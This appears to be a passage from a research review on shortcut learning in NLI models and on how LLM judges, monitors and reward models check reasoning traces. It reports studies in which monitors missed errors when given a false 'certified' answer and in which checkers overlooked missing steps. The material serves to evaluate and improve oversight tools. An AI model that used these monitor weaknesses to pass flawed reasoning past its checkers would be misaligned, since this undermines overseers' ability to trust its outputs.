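The most direct remedy was to add training examples in which the cue fails. McCoy and colleagues enlarged MultiNLI's training data by about 8 per cent with 30,000 HANS-like pairs, and BERT then scored almost perfectly on HANS. It is less clear how much BERT learned beyond the templates. When they left passive sentences with entailed hypotheses out of the added pairs, the retrained BERT got none of that type right. On another group's sentences about comparisons, retraining raised BERT's accuracy where the overlap rule fails from 28 to 73 per cent for short sentences, but only from 26 to 33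 per cent for long ones.

Larger models needed less help to avoid relying on the overlap rule. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) tested models on the part of HANS that rearranges words. The table gives three of its results. The "cue wrong" column covers the pairs for which the overlap rule gives the wrong label.

| Model | Passes over the training data | Ordinary MultiNLI test | HANS, cue right | HANS, cue wrong |
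|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base size | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 |
| RoBERTa, base size | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 |
| RoBERTa, large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 |

Between the first row and the last, the score rises by only 5.5 points on MultiNLI, the ordinary test, but by almost 89 points on examples where the cue is wrong. Two checkers with similar accuracy on ordinary data could therefore reach their verdicts in very different ways.

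The improvement was not general, as the large RoBERTa, again after six passes, scored only 23.9 per cent on the pairs in a paraphrase test where word overlap was misleading. The benefit of longer training is also disputed. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) trained the base-size RoBERTa for 20 passes instead of three, and its score on the HANS pairs that are not entailed stayed at 48.2 per cent. They used all of HANS and started from a model with more training, which may explain part of the difference.

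Rajaee and colleagues also found the opposite bias, in which BERT tended to miss entailment when the premise and hypothesis shared few words. For example, "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside", although the two sentences have no words in common. When fewer than a fifth of the hypothesis's words appeared in the premise, BERT correctly classified 96.7 per cent of the non-entailed pairs but only 55.5 per cent of the entailed ones. Three methods for reducing overlap bias did not help with these pairs.

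One of those methods trains a small model to learn the superficial cues, so that the main model can learn from what those cues don't explain. It raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs from 29.3 to 62.2 per cent, but lowered it on entailed pairs from 98.5 to 71.6 per cent. Overall accuracy rose by only three points because the loss on entailed pairs offset most of the gain on non-entailed ones.

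Fixing one shortcut can make another worse. A method that Liu and colleagues aimed at word overlap raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 63.8 to 71.0 per cent, but lowered it from 73.9 to 70.1 on pairs with misleading cues in the hypothesis. Methods aimed at length made BERT worse on HANS. Switching to a stronger model helped more consistently, as the large RoBERTa beat BERT on every type of challenge set they tried.

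### Calling a hypothesis entailed because it is true

Large language models can judge entailment from a prompt, with no training on SNLI or MultiNLI, so they need not learn those datasets' cues. But they can be misled by facts they learned elsewhere. "Google owns YouTube" does not entail "Google bought YouTube", because a company can own something that it built itself. Google did buy YouTube, though, and a model that has read this may wrongly answer that the first sentence entails the second.

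McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, call this attestation bias. A hypothesis counts as attested if the model itself says that it is true when asked about it alone. They tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B with a random-premise experiment:

1. They took pairs of short statements about the same two things, such as "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and "George Bush is a politician from Texas".
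2. They showed the model each hypothesis without its premise and asked whether it was true, false or unknown.
3. They replaced the relation in the premise with a random one that fitted the same kinds of things. The premise about Bush became "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not entail that he is a politician.
4. They asked the model whether the new premise entailed the old hypothesis, after showing it four worked examples.
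5. They compared how often the model answered "entailment" for attested hypotheses and for the others.

Since the premises were random, nearly every "entailment" answer was a mistake, although a manual check found that 9.6 per cent of the new premises did entail their hypotheses. GPT-3.5 made this mistake for 41.3 per cent of attested hypotheses and 18.8 per cent of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. Those two models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the bias probably comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

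Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true barely narrowed the gap between its rates, which were 39.0 and 17.6 per cent with that instruction.

Attested hypotheses might differ from the rest in other ways, such as covering more familiar subjects. A further experiment partly addresses this by changing the names and keeping the logic. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", just as "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith apples" entails "Helsinki exports Granny Smith apples". A model that relied only on the wording would find as many entailments after the change as before. GPT-3.5's recall of real entailments fell from 92.3 to 55.3 per cent when the new names were common ones.

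McKenna and colleagues also measured how much the bias distorts accuracy by separating pairs in which the hypothesis's truth suggests the right label from pairs in which it suggests the wrong one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when the hypothesis's truth suggested the right label and 10.8 when it suggested the wrong one. GPT-4 showed the same pattern in a smaller test with a different measure.

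A year later the problem was still severe. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3-70B without worked examples. Both scored above 80 on easy pairs, where judging by factual truth would give the right label, and almost exactly 0 on difficult pairs, where it would give the wrong one. Their remedy uses this bias. The model generates other names that make the premise true, judges the entailment for each set of names, and averages the results. If "X owns Y" entailed "X bought Y", the second statement should be true for nearly every pair of names that makes the first true. The method raised Llama's score on the difficult pairs to 23.8 and GPT-3.5-Turbo's to 10.0, which is still poor, and lowered both models' scores on the easy pairs.

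All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Auditors now use much stronger ones, such as the Claude Opus 4.6 judge in Santano's scanner, so the figures are not estimates for a current checker. They do show that a model can understand the instructions and still be influenced by a statement's truth when judging whether it follows from something else.

### Cues in data that language models write

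Language models now write much of the data that researchers once bought from crowd workers. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. They had each model write hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's training captions, then repeated the partial-input test.

A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 72 per cent on the human-written data, 86 per cent on Mistral's, 91 per cent on Llama's and 96 per cent on GPT-4's. The labels were mostly sound. The researchers agreed with 94.3 per cent of a sample of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than for the human data. GPT-4's contradictions were valid but repetitive. For a caption about two women hiking, it wrote "Two women are swimming in a pool", and the phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the training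 set GPT-4 generated.

Some of the cues appeared in both human and GPT-4 hypotheses. A classifier trained on hypotheses written by people scored 88 per cent on those written by GPT-4, higher than on the human ones. Other cues came from the prompt, whose examples contained several of the give-away words.

The researchers deliberately left the data unfiltered, and newer models with more varied prompts may produce less repetitive text. But the result suggests that when a language model writes mismatches to train or test a checker, their wording can give away the labels even if every label is correct.

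### What the shortcuts predict for consistency checkers

The shortcuts can be mapped onto consistency checking by treating the trace as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis. NLI classifiers already do a similar job when they check whether a source supports a generated text. Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023), in *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, found that such classifiers tended to reject chatbot replies containing the word "I", although human ratings on the same data were almost unrelated to it. One reply said that the speaker loved American pancakes and that they were like Scotch pancakes. The source supported only the comparison, and the human raters ignored the remark about love. A classifier that rejects the whole reply is correct under the strict NLI definition, so a cue can appear simply because the new task has different rules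 from the old one.

The pairs below are invented. Each contains a cue that points to the wrong verdict, and the last column gives a version of the pair without the cue but with the same correct verdict.

| Cue | Trace | Answer | Predicted mistake | Same case without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is true | "The largest planet is the one with the brightest rings, so it is Saturn." | "The largest planet is Jupiter." | False pass | Use two invented planets |
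| The trace repeats the answer's words | "If the train left on time, it arrives at 16:15. It left ten minutes late, so it arrives at 16:25." | "It arrives at 16:15." | False pass | Answer "A quarter past four" |
| The trace is long | A page that works out the arrival time in three ways and concludes each time that it is option B | "C" | False pass | Cut the trace to one calculation |
| The answer contains a negation | "The drug is dangerous for people with kidney disease, and this patient has it." | "This patient should not take the drug." | False alarm | Answer "This patient should avoid the drug" |

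If the checker's verdicts differ consistently between the two versions over many such pairs, that would be evidence of a shortcut. A single wrong verdict would not be enough, because it might have another cause. For the negation cue, which lies entirely in the answer, a tester could also hide the trace and see whether the verdict stays the same.

These predictions come from an older task, and some are more likely to hold than others. The strongest is that checkers will too easily pass answers they classify as true. Attestation bias appeared in models that had no NLI training, and an instruction to ignore truth did little to remove it. If a checker and the model it checks make the same factual error, the checker may pass an answer that repeats the error even when the reasoning doesn't support it. The checker may also wrongly flag an answer that follows from the reasoning if it classifies that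 answer as false.

How likely word overlap is to mislead a checker depends on the kind of checker. Rajaee and colleagues found no overlap bias in BERT before it had seen any NLI examples, but a few examples were enough to produce one. A classifier trained on NLI data is therefore more likely to have this bias than a judge that works from a prompt. Overlap may also be a less useful cue when checking reasoning against an answer, because a trace that considers every option repeats the words of the wrong answers as well as the right one. Negation became a cue because of the habits of the people who wrote SNLI's and MultiNLI's examples, so a prompted judge has no obvious reason to rely on it, though a trained checker could pick up whatever habits shaped its own examples.

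Length is the most speculative of these shortcuts. In SNLI, short hypotheses tended to be entailed, so the direct equivalent would be a checker biased towards short answers. The prediction that checkers are more likely to pass long traces needs a different argument. A long trace contains more sentences that seem to support any given answer, and its conclusion is a smaller part of the text. A checker instructed to flag thin reasoning, as Santano's is, may also come to treat length as a sign of quality.

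## Whether checkers read the reasoning or lean on the answer

A checker can take the same kind of shortcut as the NLI models by judging a trace from its final answer. Yeadon and colleagues tested how much this happens by asking models, which they call monitors, to find errors in the reasoning of the same solutions with no reference answer, with the correct one and with a false one. Finding errors is a different task from checking consistency, but in both a model can look at the answer and skip the reasoning.

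### 237 physics solutions

Yeadon and colleagues used 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. They chose questions that required several steps and had one exact answer, and dropped those that turned out to be ill-posed. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered all 79 in numbered steps. The researchers planted no errors, so these current models made every mistake themselves.

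Each solution needed two labels, one for whether the final answer was right and one for the first step, if any, that stated something false. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 labelled all 237 in a five-round debate. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. On the solutions that both sides labelled, they agreed 95.6 per cent of the time on whether the answer was right and 79.3 per cent of the time on whether there was an error. When both named a faulty step, they chose the same one only 51.4 per cent of the time.

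In the final labels, 130 solutions had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but an error in the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues call these 24 the critical set, because a monitor that checks only the answer will pass them all.

Eight monitors, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, read the solutions under these conditions:

| Condition | What the monitor receives besides the question and the solution |
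|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing |
| Hint | The correct answer, with the label "unverified" |
| Certified | The correct answer, with the label "known correct" and a warning that a right answer can follow a false step |
| Revise | Its own blind verdict, then the certified answer and a chance to change its mind |

### What the certified answer improved

The monitors' mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 in the blind condition to 0.712 with the hint and 0.796 with the certified answer. Nearly all of the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with wrong answers, so the rise is weak evidence that the monitors checked the reasoning better.

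Giving monitors the certified answer raised their mean recall on wrong-answer solutions by 0.299, and every monitor then caught at least 85 per cent of these solutions. Weak monitors did almost as well as strong ones. Qwen3-32B was close to guessing in the blind condition, with a balanced accuracy of 0.528, but caught 96.2 per cent of wrong-answer solutions when given the certified answer. Claude Fable 5, the best monitor in the blind condition, caught 98.8 per cent with the certified answer.

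On the critical set, mean recall fell by 0.083, or about two solutions out of 24. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.196 to a rise of 0.030, so we have no evidence that the certified answer helped here and no firm evidence that it did harm.

When a solution's answer is wrong, a monitor can detect that the solution contains an error by comparing the answer with the certified one, without reading any steps. Yeadon and colleagues calculated how well a program that made only this comparison would do. It would catch 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and raise no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 0.888. That is well above the monitors' average, even though the program would miss the whole critical set and could not identify which step was wrong.

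The monitors got somewhat better at finding the faulty step when they had the certified answer. They named exactly the right step in 37.9 per cent of flawed solutions, up from 26.1 per cent when blind, and some improvement remains after a correction for lucky guesses. But they also flagged a step after the first real error more often, in 34.7 per cent of flawed solutions, up from 20.9 per cent. This would fit a monitor that works backwards from the answer.

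The revise condition shows the same split. After being given the certified answer, monitors flagged 93.8 per cent of the wrong-answer solutions they had previously passed, but only 18.0 per cent of the critical ones.

### Swapping the certificate

These results compare different solutions, and the errors in the critical set may simply be harder to see. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with seven of the monitors, keeping each solution the same and changing only the answer given as correct in the prompt.

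They took 82 solutions with wrong answers and certified each wrong answer as correct. In the train example, this would mean telling the monitor that 16:25 is known to be right when the trace reached it through an addition error. The monitors flagged a share of solutions that was 0.659 lower than with the true certificate and 0.389 lower than in the blind condition, so they did much worse with a false certificate than with none.

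The false certificate even led monitors to miss errors they could find without help. In 177 cases, a monitor had named the right step when blind. Monitors passed 98 of these cases with the false certificate but only 2 with the true one.

The reverse swap used 50 sound solutions. When the prompt labelled as correct a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question, the share of solutions that the monitor flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 82.9 per cent of the new flags, the monitor placed the error in the middle of the reasoning rather than in the conclusion. Auditors may take such a specific complaint as evidence that the monitor checked that step.

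Stronger monitors were not safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84.1 per cent of the wrong-answer solutions when blind, but 26.8 per cent when the certificate matched the wrong answer. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3 and 19.2 per cent, respectively.

Some of this behaviour is reasonable. Only 24 of the 154 solutions with right answers contained an error, whereas all 83 with wrong answers did, so if the certificate is correct, a solution that agrees with it is less likely to contain an error. But the prompt stated that a right answer can follow a false step, and the monitors' job was to find that step. False certificates can also arise by accident. Of the 99 exam questions that the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that they considered wrong or physically defective.

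Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, found a similar effect in a different task. Their judges had to notice when an answer cited a technical standard that a newer one had replaced. Given the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 such citations. When the researchers added a record that wrongly listed the old standard as still in force, it caught only 1. GPT-5.5's catches fell from 23 to 9 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 17 to 9. When warned that the record might be incomplete, these three judges recovered most of the lost catches, but they also raised false alarms that the record had prevented.

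However, judges don't always defer to the prompt. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges given a reference answer ignored it when it conflicted with the answer they would have given on their own. When the researchers changed the reference to match the judge's own answer, the judge graded about as accurately as it had with the original reference. The two findings may be compatible, because a monitor may have no firm answer to a very hard physics question and so rely on the certificate, but have a firmer answer of its own on a familiar fact. In both cases, its verdict depends on an answer, either the one it was given or its own.

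### How much the critical set can show

The critical set is small, and its labels are the least certain in the study. The lead author settled 16 of its 24 labels, compared with 42 of 237 overall. The people and models that made the labels also had the reference answer, which could have led them to miss subtle errors in solutions that reached the correct answer.

Most of these errors also did little damage to the argument. In eight solutions, the model made a false statement while exploring an idea, or corrected it later. Seven contained a false side remark, and seven had a calculation mistake that didn't affect the result. The argument for the answer failed in only two. One of these was for a problem about a violin with a mute on its bridge, which asked whether the last item in a group of parameters would go up or down. The model answered "down" because the amplitude would fall, but the last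 item was a frequency, which also falls, so the answer was right by luck.

A consistency checker could reasonably pass the other 22, because the answer still follows from the reasoning as written. The labelling rules also excluded cases in which every statement is true but the argument has a gap. The critical set is therefore a poor test of whether monitors detect that an argument doesn't support its conclusion. These problems affect the swap experiment less, because its main comparison depends on which answers were wrong, and the annotators rarely disagreed about that. The reverse swap does depend on the 50 sound solutions actually being sound.

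Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, ran a much larger test of right answers with bad arguments. They made 1,001 cases by damaging the reasoning in correct solutions to mathematics problems without changing the answers. Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as detecting the flaw. Claude Fable 5 did best, detecting 83.4 per cent, while GPT-5 detected 51.6 per cent and the older o1 only 25.2 per cent. All nine did far better when the answer and the reasoning were both right or both wrong. They gave full marks to at least 90.5 per cent of the sound solutions and marked down at least 97.4 per cent of those where both were wrong.

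The 1,001 cases contain four kinds of damage, and they matter differently for consistency:

| Damage | Cases | Does the answer follow from the written reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a fact from the question that the solution uses | 258 | Yes, but the solution now assumes something that the question doesn't state |
| Shuffling the steps | 259 | Arguably, since every step is still there |
| Deleting an essential step | 228 | Not without filling the gap |
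| Replacing the argument with a circular one | 256 | No |

The models caught most of the circular arguments, but every model did poorly on missing steps. Some of those cases are debatable. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The damaged solution goes from the 40 miles left after the first stop to the 25 miles between stops without showing the subtraction of 15. Many teachers would accept that. The human graders in the study were also close to chance on missing steps, and they saw only the easier problems. One of the circular solutions is debatable too. It is full of invented principles, but it also includes the calculation that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 vehicles, which does confirm the answer. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks.

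Sun and colleagues also tested four models with downloadable weights by taking damaged solutions that each model had wrongly accepted and adding one to the final number. The models then changed their verdict in 50.5 to 87.3 per cent of cases. The new verdicts were correct, since the changed answer was wrong and no longer matched the steps. But the reasoning was already damaged before the change, and the models had not flagged it.

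### Comparing conclusions and checking support

A consistency checker can compare the trace's stated conclusion with the final answer, or it can check whether the steps support that conclusion. The table shows where these two checks give different results for some invented replies to the train question.

| Trace | Answer | Comparing conclusions | Checking support |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An hour after 14:40 is 15:40, and 35 minutes more makes 16:15, so B." | B | Pass | Pass |
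| "An hour after 14:40 is 15:40, and 35 minutes more makes 16:15, so B." | C | Flag | Flag |
| "Trains on this line are usually punctual, so it arrives at 16:15, which is B." | B | Pass | Flag |
| "Trains on this line are usually punctual, so it arrives at 16:25, which is C." | C | Pass | Flag |

Comparing the conclusion of the reasoning with the final answer is a legitimate way to catch an answer that reverses its reasoning. If a checker is only supposed to find such reversals, the comparison isn't a shortcut. But it doesn't test whether the reasoning supports the answer, for example whether the punctuality of trains is a reason to believe the answer 16:15. A high consistency rate from such a checker means that models' answers rarely contradict the conclusions of their reasoning, but it doesn't show that the arguments are good.

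Some prompts ask for both checks but only one verdict. The verifier in *In-Token Rationality Optimization* (2025) is told to check that each step follows from the one before, that there are no critical mathematical, logical or factual errors, and that the final answer results from the steps, and then to reply "Consistent" or "Inconsistent". A judge could see that the last line matches an answer it believes and reply "Consistent" without doing most of these checks, and the verdict would not show that it had skipped them. The findings of Yeadon and colleagues apply most directly to checkers like this one, because they are asked to find errors, among other things.

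These results apply less directly to a checker that never sees an answer key. The blind condition is the closest to ordinary consistency checking, because the monitors could read each solution's conclusion but weren't told it was correct. The large drop appeared when the prompt also called the conclusion "known correct". It isn't clear how much of the drop would remain if the prompt presented the answer only as the model's own, so 0.659 is not an estimate for consistency checkers in general. The drop is a good reason to keep answer keys out of their prompts. *ChainUQ* (2026) withholds the answer key when its judge labels individual reasoning steps, so that the labels don't simply repeat whether the answer was right. The judge still sees the model's own conclusion.

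Judges can check support better when given clear instructions to do so. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested three prompts on reasoning with known flaws. When asked only whether there was a factual or logical error, the judge detected 31 per cent of cases with a missing premise. Adding definitions of the possible flaws, including omission, raised this to 79 per cent without increasing false alarms. An extra instruction to look for missing premises raised it to 90 per cent, but the judge then flagged half of the sound cases, up from a fifth. The judge detected contradictions much more easily, catching over 75 per cent under every prompt. A checker given a vague prompt therefore seems likely to catch contradictions but overlook missing premises.

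### Reward models that hardly need the question

Reward models score a model's outputs, either to train it or to pick the best of several attempts. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (February 2025) removed or altered parts of mathematics problems and their solutions and measured how much the scores changed. Removing the question generally changed the scores least. Removing the second half of the steps often changed them more, and removing everything except the final answer changed them most.

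They also let the reward models choose among several solutions and recorded how often the choice was correct. The table shows average accuracy over four sets of mathematics problems, for a strong and a weak solver with different reward models.

| What the reward model saw | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, best of 16 | Llama 3.2 1B, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model, one attempt | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
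| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| First half of the steps missing | 65.5 | 32.2 |
| Second half of the steps missing | 64.6 | 32.6 |
| Solution with a different question | 65.4 | 24.0 |

For the strong solver, removing the question reduced the reward model's benefit by only 0.4 points, but that benefit was only about two points. The weak solver is a clearer test because the reward model's choice matters more. Removing the question there reduced the benefit by three points, about as much as removing half the steps, and a mismatched question eliminated it entirely. So the claim that a missing question barely affects reward models holds for their scores and for the strong solver, but less well for the weak one.

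These reward models are supposed to estimate whether a solution is correct, which depends on the question, so ignoring the question would be a fault. But they may not be ignoring it. A solution usually repeats the important numbers, so a reader can reconstruct much of the problem from the solution alone, and the models did react when the question was present but didn't fit the solution.

A good consistency checker, by contrast, should usually give the same verdict without the question, because whether 16:15 follows from "15:40 plus 35 minutes" doesn't depend on what was asked. It may need the list of options to know that B means 16:15, and it needs the question if it also has to judge whether the reasoning is relevant. Otherwise, withholding the question can help, because it makes it harder for the checker to solve the problem and grade the answer instead. For this reason, *The Chain Holds,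 the Answer Folds* (2026) gives the judge that identifies a trace's conclusion only the trace and the permitted letters. It would be more worrying if changing the question, rather than removing it, strongly affected the checker's verdicts. If someone altered the departure time in the question but left the trace and answer alone, the answer would become wrong but would still follow from the trace.

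A checker's reaction to missing steps is harder to interpret. Removing early steps should strongly affect a checker that tests whether the reasoning supports the answer, but not one that only compares conclusions. However, the experiment by Xu and colleagues doesn't separate the effect of a missing reason from the effect of an unusual-looking solution. Cutting the second half of the steps also removes the conclusion, and a reward model could lower its score just because the text stops abruptly.

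Other results suggest that models often overlook gaps when the text still reads smoothly. Sun and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a reward model trained to score each step, caught 91 per cent of the circular arguments but only 49 per cent of the solutions with an essential step missing. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) deleted steps from the middle of 450 correct solutions and asked GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini to rate from 0 to 4 how complete the reasoning was. They always kept the opening and the conclusion, so deleting 70 per cent of the middle steps removed about two-fifths of the whole solution, yet the average rating was still around 3. All three judges were more generous than the reference ratings, which are an imperfect standard because they came from GPT-4.1 when it could see the deleted steps.

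### The tests that are missing

No published study appears to run a partial-input test or a word-overlap test directly on a checker of consistency between reasoning and answer. The certificate swap is similar in that it changes one part of the input and keeps the rest, but it adds an answer key that most consistency checkers are not given.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, hide part of the input by deleting the answer wherever it appears in a trace. They then have GPT-4o-mini infer the answer from the trace twice, once with the question and once without. If the two replies agree, the trace counts as sufficient. This measures the quality of the trace and assumes the verifier is capable. A partial-input test of a checker would instead take the trace's quality as given and measure the checker's ability.

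Tests of whether models rely on shortcuts exist for a neighbouring task. *JustLogic* (2025) asks models whether a statement is true, false or uncertain given a paragraph of premises. A simple classifier that saw only the statement scored 63.2 per cent, and a rule based on shared words scored 71.8 per cent, although neither did any reasoning. *JustLogic* then rescored the language models on the items where the word rule gives the wrong label, to see how much of their accuracy could have come from that rule.

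The same could be done for consistency checkers. A researcher could hide the trace to test whether a checker relies on the answer. If the checker still caught many of the mismatches, the most likely reason would be that mismatched answers are more often wrong. The researcher would then restore the traces and look at cases where that cue misleads, such as the one where the trace describes one curtain but the model correctly answers two. To test for reliance on word overlap, the researcher could use traces that end by mentioning a rejected option. A trace might read "It arrives at 16:15, so B. Option C would need a journey of 105 minutes." If the model then answers C, a checker that matches the answer to the last option mentioned will miss the mismatch.

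## Checking with the answer hidden

The simplest way to keep a checker from relying on the final answer is to hide it. A reader, who may be a person or a model, sees the trace without the answer and picks the option the reasoning reaches, or replies "inconclusive". A separate step then compares this reply with the original answer and flags the case if the two differ or the reply is "inconclusive".

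Hiding the answer stops a reader from passing a trace because its answer looks right, or from matching words in the answer with words in the trace. It also stops the reader from working backwards from the answer to find an error, as the monitors did when they had a certified answer. The reader can still ignore the trace and solve the question itself. The table shows what different readers would return for some invented traces about the train that leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes.

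| Trace with the final answer removed | Has the question, follows the trace | Has the question, solves it | Has only the trace and the permitted letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An hour after 14:40 is 15:40, and 35 minutes more makes 16:15, so B." | B | B | B |
| "An hour after 14:40 is 15:40, and 35 minutes more makes 16:15." | B | B | No conclusion |
| "An hour after 14:40 is 15:40." | Inconclusive | B | No conclusion |
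| "An hour after 14:40 is 15:40, and 35 minutes more makes 16:25, so C." | C | B | C |

A reader who solves the question can make two kinds of mistake. After the last trace, the reader would raise a false alarm if the model answered C and miss a real mismatch if it answered B. In general, such a reader passes too many right answers and flags too many wrong ones.

### Readers that solve the question

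How easily a reader can answer without relying on the trace depends on the task. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut traces into ten pieces, gave weaker models longer and longer openings, and asked for an immediate answer each time. They recorded when each model first answered correctly. On MMLU-Pro's knowledge questions, 64.4 per cent of these first correct answers came before the trace had stated the answer. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 94.5 per cent came at or after that point. The weaker models were trying to solve the questions, so these figures show how much opportunity a reader has to solve a question itself, not how often it does so when asked only to report the trace's conclusion.

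Telling the reader what its job is may not be enough. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, with and without explanations of how the classifiers worked. Half of the test cases were classifier errors, so a reader that always gave the true label would score 0.5. Readers that saw only the task and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, and explanations changed their predictions little. Explicitly telling readers to simulate the classifier generally lowered their scores. A trace should be harder to ignore than these explanations, because it concerns the question the reader has to answer.

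A researcher can measure the problem by also giving the reader the question without the trace. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) does this for explanations in general. It subtracts the reader's success rate without the explanation from its success rate with it, separately for explanations that give the answer away and those that don't, then averages the two differences. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) used a similar baseline for traces in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* On medical calculations, five models agreed with one another 25 per cent of the time with no reasoning to read and 66 per cent of the time when they shared a trace. The traces therefore affected these readers' answers, sometimes leading them to the same wrong one.

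### The trace inconsistency rate in six languages

Ovalle and colleagues applied the answer-hidden procedure to 66,615 responses from six Llama and Qwen models. The questions came from Global MMLU, a multilingual multiple-choice knowledge test, and covered subjects such as history, politics and geography. Another model, Command R+, translated the non-English responses into English. The judge, Llama-4-Scout, which was also one of the six models under test, saw the question, the options and the trace.

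The table gives the range of trace inconsistency rates across the six models. The last two columns are averages over the models. The figures for right answers follow from the published overall rates, accuracies and rates for wrong answers.

| Language | Lowest to highest rate (%) | Average for right answers (%) | Average for wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9–3.1 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| Spanish | 1.7–4.2 | 1.4 | 12.3 |
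| Ukrainian | 2.3–4.9 | 1.3 | 13.9 |
| Arabic | 3.2–6.1 | 1.5 | 18.2 |
| Hindi | 3.2–8.0 | 1.9 | 21.4 |
| Korean | 8.5–13.3 | 7.9 | 22.5 |

The measure is a weaker test of whether the reasoning supports the answer than its name suggests. The judge must pick the option that the trace most likely supported or concluded, even if the support was weak or confused. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the trace concludes that the answer is Mars "because Mars is the biggest planet", and the judge should reply with the option for Mars. The judge lists errors such as unsupported claims separately, and they don't affect the rate. So the rate mostly measures whether the trace's conclusion matches the answer, with an added penalty for traces that don't clearly support any option.

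### What 24 validation cases can support

To validate the judge, Ovalle and colleagues collected 72 human annotations of traces from different languages and models. They dropped the cases on which the two annotators disagreed (their kappa was 0.7) and compared the judge with the human consensus on the remaining 24. The judge agreed with the consensus in 15 of these (62.5 per cent), with a kappa of 0.53.

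With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that agreement runs from about 43 to 79 per cent. Excluding the traces that people disagreed on probably also made the judge seem more reliable, since those traces are likely to be harder for a model too.

The disagreements are also hard to reconcile with the measured rates. If the 24 cases were typical, people and the judge would choose differently on more than a third of all traces. But in English the judge's choice differed from the model's answer at most 3.1 per cent of the time, so people would have to disagree with the models' answers on about a third of English traces, and the judge would be missing most of those mismatches. That is possible, because the judge had to pick an option even on weak evidence, whereas people could mark a trace inconclusive. Otherwise, the 24 cases must have been much harder than usual, and we can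 infer little from them about the judge's accuracy on ordinary traces.

Even if the checker had raised no false alarms on the 24 sound traces, its false-alarm rate could still have been almost 12 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, which is higher than nearly all of the measured rates. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 sound traces with no false alarms. The 24 traces also cover six languages, an average of four per language, which is too few to tell whether the checker does worse on Korean than on English.

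The sample shows that the judge extracts answers much better than chance. It isn't enough to establish that one model's true rate is 1 per cent and another's is 3, or that the difference between English and Korean comes from the models' reasoning.

### Where the gap between languages comes from

When the results are split by correctness, the average rate for right answers is between 1.3 and 1.9 per cent in every language except Korean. This gives little support to Ovalle and colleagues' conclusion that models working in lower-resourced languages often get the right answer for the wrong reasons.

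The Korean exception comes largely from one subject. In world history, 44 to 51 per cent of the right answers in Korean counted as inconsistent, depending on the model. In most other subjects and languages, the rates were in the low single figures. If the eleven subjects had equal numbers of questions, world history alone would account for more than four of the 7.9 points. All six models had the same jump, and their accuracy on these questions was normal, at 77 to 86 per cent. A fault in the data seems more likely than a failure of reasoning only in Korean world history. For example, the judge may have received some of the options in a different order from the models.

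The contrast between scripts also shrinks without Korean. The two languages in Latin script average 2.7 per cent overall, while the other four average 6.4 per cent with Korean and 4.9 per cent without it.

The remaining difference is mostly in wrong answers, which are more common outside English and which the judge flags more often there. Some of these flags are probably correct, since a model that reasons to the right option and then gives another will be wrong. Ovalle and colleagues also suggest that inconsistency in wrong answers may reflect the model's uncertainty. But a judge that solves the question itself would produce the same pattern, because it would disagree mainly with wrong answers.

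The judge's ability to solve the questions itself can't fully explain why it chose the same answers as the models. On English questions, when a model answered wrongly, the judge chose the same wrong option 87 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Models do share some misconceptions, but a judge that answers 87 per cent of English questions correctly would be unlikely to repeat so many errors without reading the traces.

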